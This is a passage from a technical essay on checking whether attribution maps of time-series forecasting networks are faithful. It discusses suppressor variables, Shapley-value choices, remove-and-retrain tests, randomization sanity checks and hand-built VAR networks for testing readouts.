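A score against the true graph can distinguish the rows of this table but not the columns. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) also raises this difficulty.

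A transformer can fail to learn a dependence that a simpler model partly recovers. In *Statistical benchmarking of transformer models in low signal-to-noise time-series forecasting*, Garcia and Remy (2026) simulated ten series with 20 features each and trained on 2,500 time steps. Because they wrote the simulation, they knew the best possible forecast and could correlate each model's forecasts with it on new data. At their lowest noise level, the transformer reached a correlation of 0.73 when each target depended on its own series' features one step back, and 0.59 when it depended on the current features of other series. When the target depended on other series' features one step back, the transformer's correlation was only 0.03. The lasso reached 0.46 on the same task, so the training data did contain usable information about that dependence.

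That last transformer didn't learn the true graph, so a faithful map of what it learned can't match that graph. Anyone who graded the map against the simulation would wrongly conclude that the readout had failed.

Real data can produce the same situation. *You Mostly Walk Alone* examined networks that predict the paths of pedestrians and vehicles, and whose designers had said they reason about interactions. On three common benchmarks, neighbours contributed almost nothing to the predictions, about as much as a random agent added to the scene. A readout that misses real interactions could also give that result. But cutting the neighbours out of one network, Trajectron++, raised its average error on pedestrian data only from 0.30 to 0.31. On basketball data, the same readout found clear contributions from other players, and cutting them out raised the error from 4.86 to 6.62. So the readout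 can detect interactions when a network uses them, and the near-zero scores on the other benchmarks are probably right.

The opposite error is easier to overlook because it scores well against the reference. For example, a procedure could ignore the network and score each past value by its absolute correlation with the target. In the three-variable process, with three candidate lags and no self-links, $y(t-1)\to z(t)$ gets 0.71 and $x(t-2)\to y(t)$ gets 0.61, while no absent link gets more than 0.44, so the ranking is perfect, with an AUROC of 1. But the procedure would give the same scores for PatchTST, which uses neither link, and for an untrained network.

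### Forecasts that bypass the graph

Some forecasting networks come with a graph that is supposed to explain them. *Forecasting Is Not Attribution* uses the term "attribution bypass" for cases where such a network forecasts well but its sensitivities don't follow the graph, for example because it relies on the target's own past.

The experiments use simulated advertising data. An encoder estimates a graph, and a decoder makes the forecasts, passing information between variables only along the links of whatever graph it receives. The experimenters replace one variable's history with zeros, an average or another shop's history, and record how much the forecasts of every other variable change. They rank the links by the size of these changes and score the ranking with a normalized AUPRC, $(\text{AUPRC}-\pi)/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of candidate links that are true. Guessing scores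 about 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Graph given to the decoder | Squared error, 7 steps ahead | Normalized AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | 0.004 | 0.807 |
| Learned links that pass stability selection | 0.004 | 0.091 |
| No links | 0.004 | −0.005 |
| All possible links | 0.004 | −0.047 |

The forecast errors are nearly identical, so they can't be used to tell which decoder follows the true graph. The grades could be low even if the readout worked. Without links, no variable can affect another's forecast, so the grade must be near zero. With all links, the decoder averages the messages from all the variables with equal weights, so it can do little to favour the true sources.

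In a different simulation, the experimenters froze a trained decoder and changed only its graph. The decoder had trained with a learned graph that, after the usual cutoff, contained all 110 possible links, although only 25 were real. Replacing the learned graph with the true one raised the decoder's grade from −0.044 to 0.894.

The paper takes this as proof that the measure works and that the decoder can use a correct graph. It is good evidence for the measure but weaker evidence about the decoder, because after the swap only true links can carry information, so almost any decoder that passes messages would get a high grade. The swap didn't improve the forecasts, and the squared error rose from 0.336 to 0.360.

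In the same simulation, one learned graph fit the data better than it fit the network. The encoder's link scores had an AUROC of 0.75 against the true graph, but the sensitivities of the decoder that used the encoder's graph had a normalized AUPRC of −0.036. The encoder's ranking would therefore have been a wrong explanation of the forecasts, even though it was roughly right about the market.

### Should behaviour outside the data count?

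Setting a shop's advertising to zero while leaving everything else unchanged can produce an input unlike any in the data. Training doesn't constrain the forecasts there. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* therefore requires that two models with the same forecasts on real data get the same attributions. It tests this with three small models of one series:

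$$\begin{aligned}
f_1&=\beta\,x(t-1)\\
f_2&=\beta\,x(t-1)+\gamma\,x(t-2)\\
f_3&=\beta\,x(t-1)+\gamma\,\big[x(t-1)-\delta\,x(t-2)\big]
\end{aligned}$$

For $f_1$ and $f_2$, the data follow $x(t-1)=\delta\,x(t-2)+\text{noise}$. For $f_3$ there is no noise, so the bracket is always zero and $f_3$ makes the same forecasts as $f_1$. By the paper's standard, the older value $x(t-2)$ should score zero in $f_1$ and $f_3$ and above zero in $f_2$. These are some of its scores:

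| Method | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

FIT and WinIT replace a removed value with one that is realistic given the other inputs. This avoids the false link in $f_3$, but both methods miss the real one in $f_2$. Dynamask passes all three tests, but only because the paper counts its 0.01 for $f_2$ as a detected link. The paper counts the same 0.01 from TS-MULE for $f_1$ as an error.

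KernelSHAP's zero for $f_1$ also conflicts with a theorem in the paper that Shapley values credit the older value in $f_1$ because of autocorrelation. The theorem holds only for conditional Shapley values, which fill in hidden inputs with values that fit the visible ones. If the series has mean zero, revealing $x(t-2)$ first moves the expected forecast of $f_1$ from 0 to $\beta\delta\,x(t-2)$, and revealing it second changes nothing, so it gets the average, $\tfrac12\beta\delta\,x(t-2)$. Marginal Shapley values fill in hidden inputs ignoring the visible ones, so an input with no weight in a linear model always gets zero.

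*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends marginal Shapley values for explaining a model and conditional ones for exploring relationships in the data, though it notes that marginal values force the model to extrapolate. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) reached much the same view. With a lasso model, it found that conditional values recovered more of the true inputs because they spread credit among correlated inputs.

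There is a good argument for the paper's requirement. If two inputs always move together in the data, the network's response when they separate depends partly on its random initial weights. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) reports that one can change the output of explanation methods without reducing model performance.

But the requirement gives an odd result in the example meant to support it. The paper defines an input as linked to the forecast if the forecast still varies with that input once all the others are known. In the data for $f_3$, $x(t-1)$ and $x(t-2)$ each determine the other, so once $x(t-2)$ is known, $x(t-1)$ is fixed. By this definition, $x(t-1)$ has no link to the forecast either, even for $f_1$. The paper still draws that link for $f_1$, which computes its forecast from $x(t-1)$ alone.

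A model that computes $\beta\delta\,x(t-2)$ would also make the same forecasts on these data as $f_1$, so the two would have to get the same attribution even though they read different inputs. If the sensor failed between the two readings, the models' forecasts would differ. The requirement therefore suits asking what a network has learned about its data, but not what it will do when the inputs change. A VAR can't determine which input deserves the credit, because a regression on two perfectly correlated predictors has no unique solution, so the fair way to score such inputs is as a group.

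Most real inputs are not perfectly correlated, so accurate forecasts do limit how wrong the weights can be. For a linear network, a weight that is off by $\eta$ raises the error variance by at least $\eta^2$ times the variance left in that input once all the other inputs are known. For $x(t-3)$ in the three-variable process, that remaining variance is $1/(1+0.5^2+0.6^2)\approx0.62$. If the network's error variance for $z$ is within 1% of the minimum, its weight on $x(t-3)$ can be off by at most about 0.13. For a series with variance 1 and an autocorrelation of 0.95, the remaining variance is only 0.05, so a weight could be off by 0.44 within the same 1% limit.

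### Inputs that help without being related to the target

Sometimes a network correctly gives a large weight to an input that has no relation to the target. Suppose a river gauge reads the water level plus an error that depends on the temperature, and a thermometer next to it records that temperature. The level determines the flow at a town downstream a day later, and the temperature doesn't affect the flow at all. Write $s$ for the level, $r$ for the temperature, $g$ for the gauge and $q$ for the flow:

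$$g(t)=s(t)+r(t),\qquad q(t)=s(t-1)+\varepsilon(t)$$

Let $s$, $r$ and $\varepsilon$ be independent of each other and over time, each with variance 1. The best forecast from the two instruments is $\hat q(t)=g(t-1)-r(t-1)$. A forecast from the gauge alone has an error variance of at least 1.5. Subtracting the temperature from the gauge reading lowers this minimum to 1, although the temperature is uncorrelated with the flow at every lag.

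Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues used small examples of this kind to warn against reading a linear model's weights as evidence of where a signal comes from. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists many attribution methods that credit suppressors, including gradients, relevance propagation, permutation importance and Shapley values. Keeping only the highest scores doesn't solve the problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes cases where the suppressor's weight is more than twice that of the informative input.

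The 2026 paper treats this as a serious defect because people tend to assume that a highlighted input is related to the target. The paper also questions what it means for a model to "use" an input. The river forecast equals $s(t-1)$, so it never varies with the weather, but heating the thermometer with a lighter would change it.

When checking a network, it seems correct to credit the suppressor, because the network does give it a weight of −1 and would forecast worse without it. That weight would still be scored as an error against a bivariate Granger test, which finds no link from temperature to flow, or against the simulator's own graph, which contains no such link. A conditional test that includes the gauge finds the link, and a fitted VAR gives the same coefficient of −1.

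### Testing the network and the data

One can often tell which is wrong by testing the network, the data and the readout separately. The easiest test is to compare forecasts. In a simulation, the standard is the best possible predictor, as in Garcia and Remy's benchmark. With real data, nobody knows the best possible predictor, but a well-tuned VAR gives a minimum standard. If the VAR forecasts new data better than the network does, the network has missed something or learned something false. If the network forecasts better, the VAR has probably missed something.

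Another test shows which inputs the forecasts vary with on real data. The paper with the three small models suggests checking, for each link, whether the input is still related to the network's forecast once the other inputs are known. The simplest way is to run the regression that produced the reference again, with the network's forecasts as the target. The forecasts contain no noise, so for a linear network the regression recovers the weights exactly, provided that there are enough windows and no input is an exact linear combination of the others. If the regression explains nearly all the variance of the forecasts, the network is close to linear on these data. Otherwise, the network is doing something nonlinear, and the test needs a nonlinear model.

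Removing an input from the data and retraining the network answers a different question. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test, known as ROAR, for image classifiers. The experimenter ranks the inputs by importance, deletes the top ones from both the training and the test data, trains a new network and measures how much accuracy falls. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that earlier tests deleted inputs only at test time, so accuracy could have fallen either because the deleted inputs mattered or because the network had never seen inputs with such gaps.

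ROAR deletes inputs and retrains the network without them. If accuracy falls, the deleted inputs held information that the others could not replace. If it doesn't, the deleted inputs may be useless, or another input may contain the same information. Neither result shows what the original network did, because ROAR trains a new one. This makes it more like a Granger test that uses a network for the regressions, so it mainly checks the reference.

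Duplicated information also causes problems without retraining. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two internal parts of a network, $A$ and $B$, copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Switching off either part alone changes nothing, so a test that removes one part at a time would find that neither matters. The same could happen with two nearly identical series in a forecaster, and removing them together as well as separately would reveal it.

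### Testing the readout

A readout should give a different result for a trained network than for one with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced this test for images, and *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) applied it to time-series networks by randomizing one layer after another, from output to input.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns it into a significance test. The title refers to a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, by the standard analysis of the time, found activity that seemed to respond to pictures of people. For a forecaster, one would compute a grade $T$ for the trained network's map, such as its AUROC against the reference, then re-initialize the network $B$ times and grade each random network's map in the same way. The p-value is

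$$p=\frac{1+\#\{\text{random networks that score at least }T\}}{B+1}$$

so 20 random networks are enough to get just below 0.05.

One of the paper's experiments used simple classifiers to detect the sentiment of film reviews from the internal activity of the language model BERT. At every layer, the classifiers did much better than chance, but not significantly better on the trained model than on 100 randomly initialized copies. In a similar experiment on parts of speech, only the middle layers of the trained model gave better results than the random copies. Much of the information was already in the input and survived the random layers.

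The same mistake is easy to make with time series. Suppose there are ten series, ten candidate lags and 20 true links, all at lag 1. Excluding self-links, there are 900 candidates. An untrained recurrent network may depend mostly on the latest values because the influence of older ones fades, so suppose its map ranks all 90 links at lag 1 first, in random order. Each true link then outranks the 810 links at longer lags and, on average, half of the 70 absent links at lag 1. The AUROC is $(810+35)/880\approx0.96$, so the same score from a trained network does not show that it has learned anything.

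*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a readout can fail the test for reasons other than ignoring the weights. A readout can also pass and be wrong. For example, the product $|W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}|$ passes the test because it changes completely when the weights do, but it can give a score of zero to an input that determines the forecast.

A stricter test uses a network with hand-set weights, so its correct map is known. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) built an image classifier this way. A network that computes a VAR is much easier to build. For any number $a$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-a)=a$, so two hidden units per target are enough to reproduce a VAR equation exactly. For $z$ in the three-variable process, one unit receives $0.7\,y(t-1)+0.2\,z(t-1)$, the other receives the same sum with the sign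 reversed, and the output subtracts the second from the first. Every other input has a weight of zero.

If a readout gives $x$ a score for target $z$ in this network, the readout is wrong, since nothing else could have caused the error. One can make the test harder by adding hidden units that take $x$ as input but cancel each other out, which should leave the score of $x$ at zero. One can also shrink a coefficient, which should change the map. Some of the weight and attention readouts described earlier would fail.

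A readout that works on a hand-built network could still fail on a trained one, which has many small leftover weights, but a readout that fails on the hand-built network is unlikely to do better on one that nobody understands.

### Does the network really use $x$ to predict $z$?

Return to the attribution that shows a link from $x(t-3)$ to $z(t)$. Suppose the network forecasts one step ahead, receives all three series, and works with the same preprocessing as the VAR. This rules out the simplest mismatches. Suppose also that, unknown to the analyst, the network uses $x(t-3)$ partly as a stand-in for $y(t-1)$:

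$$\hat z(t)=0.35\,y(t-1)+0.23\,x(t-3)+0.26\,z(t-1)$$

The analyst first runs the readout on the hand-set network. The readout gives $x$ a score of zero, so it doesn't produce a false link there. In 20 untrained copies of the real network, $x(t-3)$ never gets as large a share of the total score as in the trained network, which gives a p-value of 0.048.

The network's forecasts have an error variance of about 1.13, while a VAR with three lags and plenty of data gets close to 1.00. On 1,000 new time steps this difference is more than five standard errors, so the network has learned something wrong. Its forecasts still correlate at 0.95 with the best possible ones, so they would look excellent if nobody had fitted the VAR.

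Regressing the network's forecasts on its inputs then gives $x(t-3)$ a weight of 0.23, so the link in the map reflects a real dependence in the network. Finally, the analyst retrains without $x$. The lowest possible error is still 1.00, so a well-trained network doesn't need $x$. Without $y$, it would be 1.52. The readout and the reference are therefore both right, and the error is the network's dependence on $x$.

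Other culprits would leave different traces:

| Culprit | Score for $x$ in the hand-set network | Network's forecast error | Weight on $x(t-3)$ when regressing the forecasts | Error after retraining without $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Zero | Higher than the VAR's | Not zero | No higher |
| Readout | Often above zero | Same as the VAR's | Zero | No higher |
| Reference | Zero | Lower than the VAR's | Not zero | Higher |

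The last row could occur if the instrument for $y$ is noisy and BIC selects two lags. Then $x(t-3)$ helps to predict $z$, but the VAR has no term for it.

Sometimes the hand-set network gives $x$ zero, the forecasts are as good as the VAR's, and the regression finds no weight on $x(t-3)$, yet the gradients still show a strong link. The tiny ripple described earlier, $0.01\sin(100x)$, would have this effect. In that case, changing the input by one standard deviation would hardly move the forecast.
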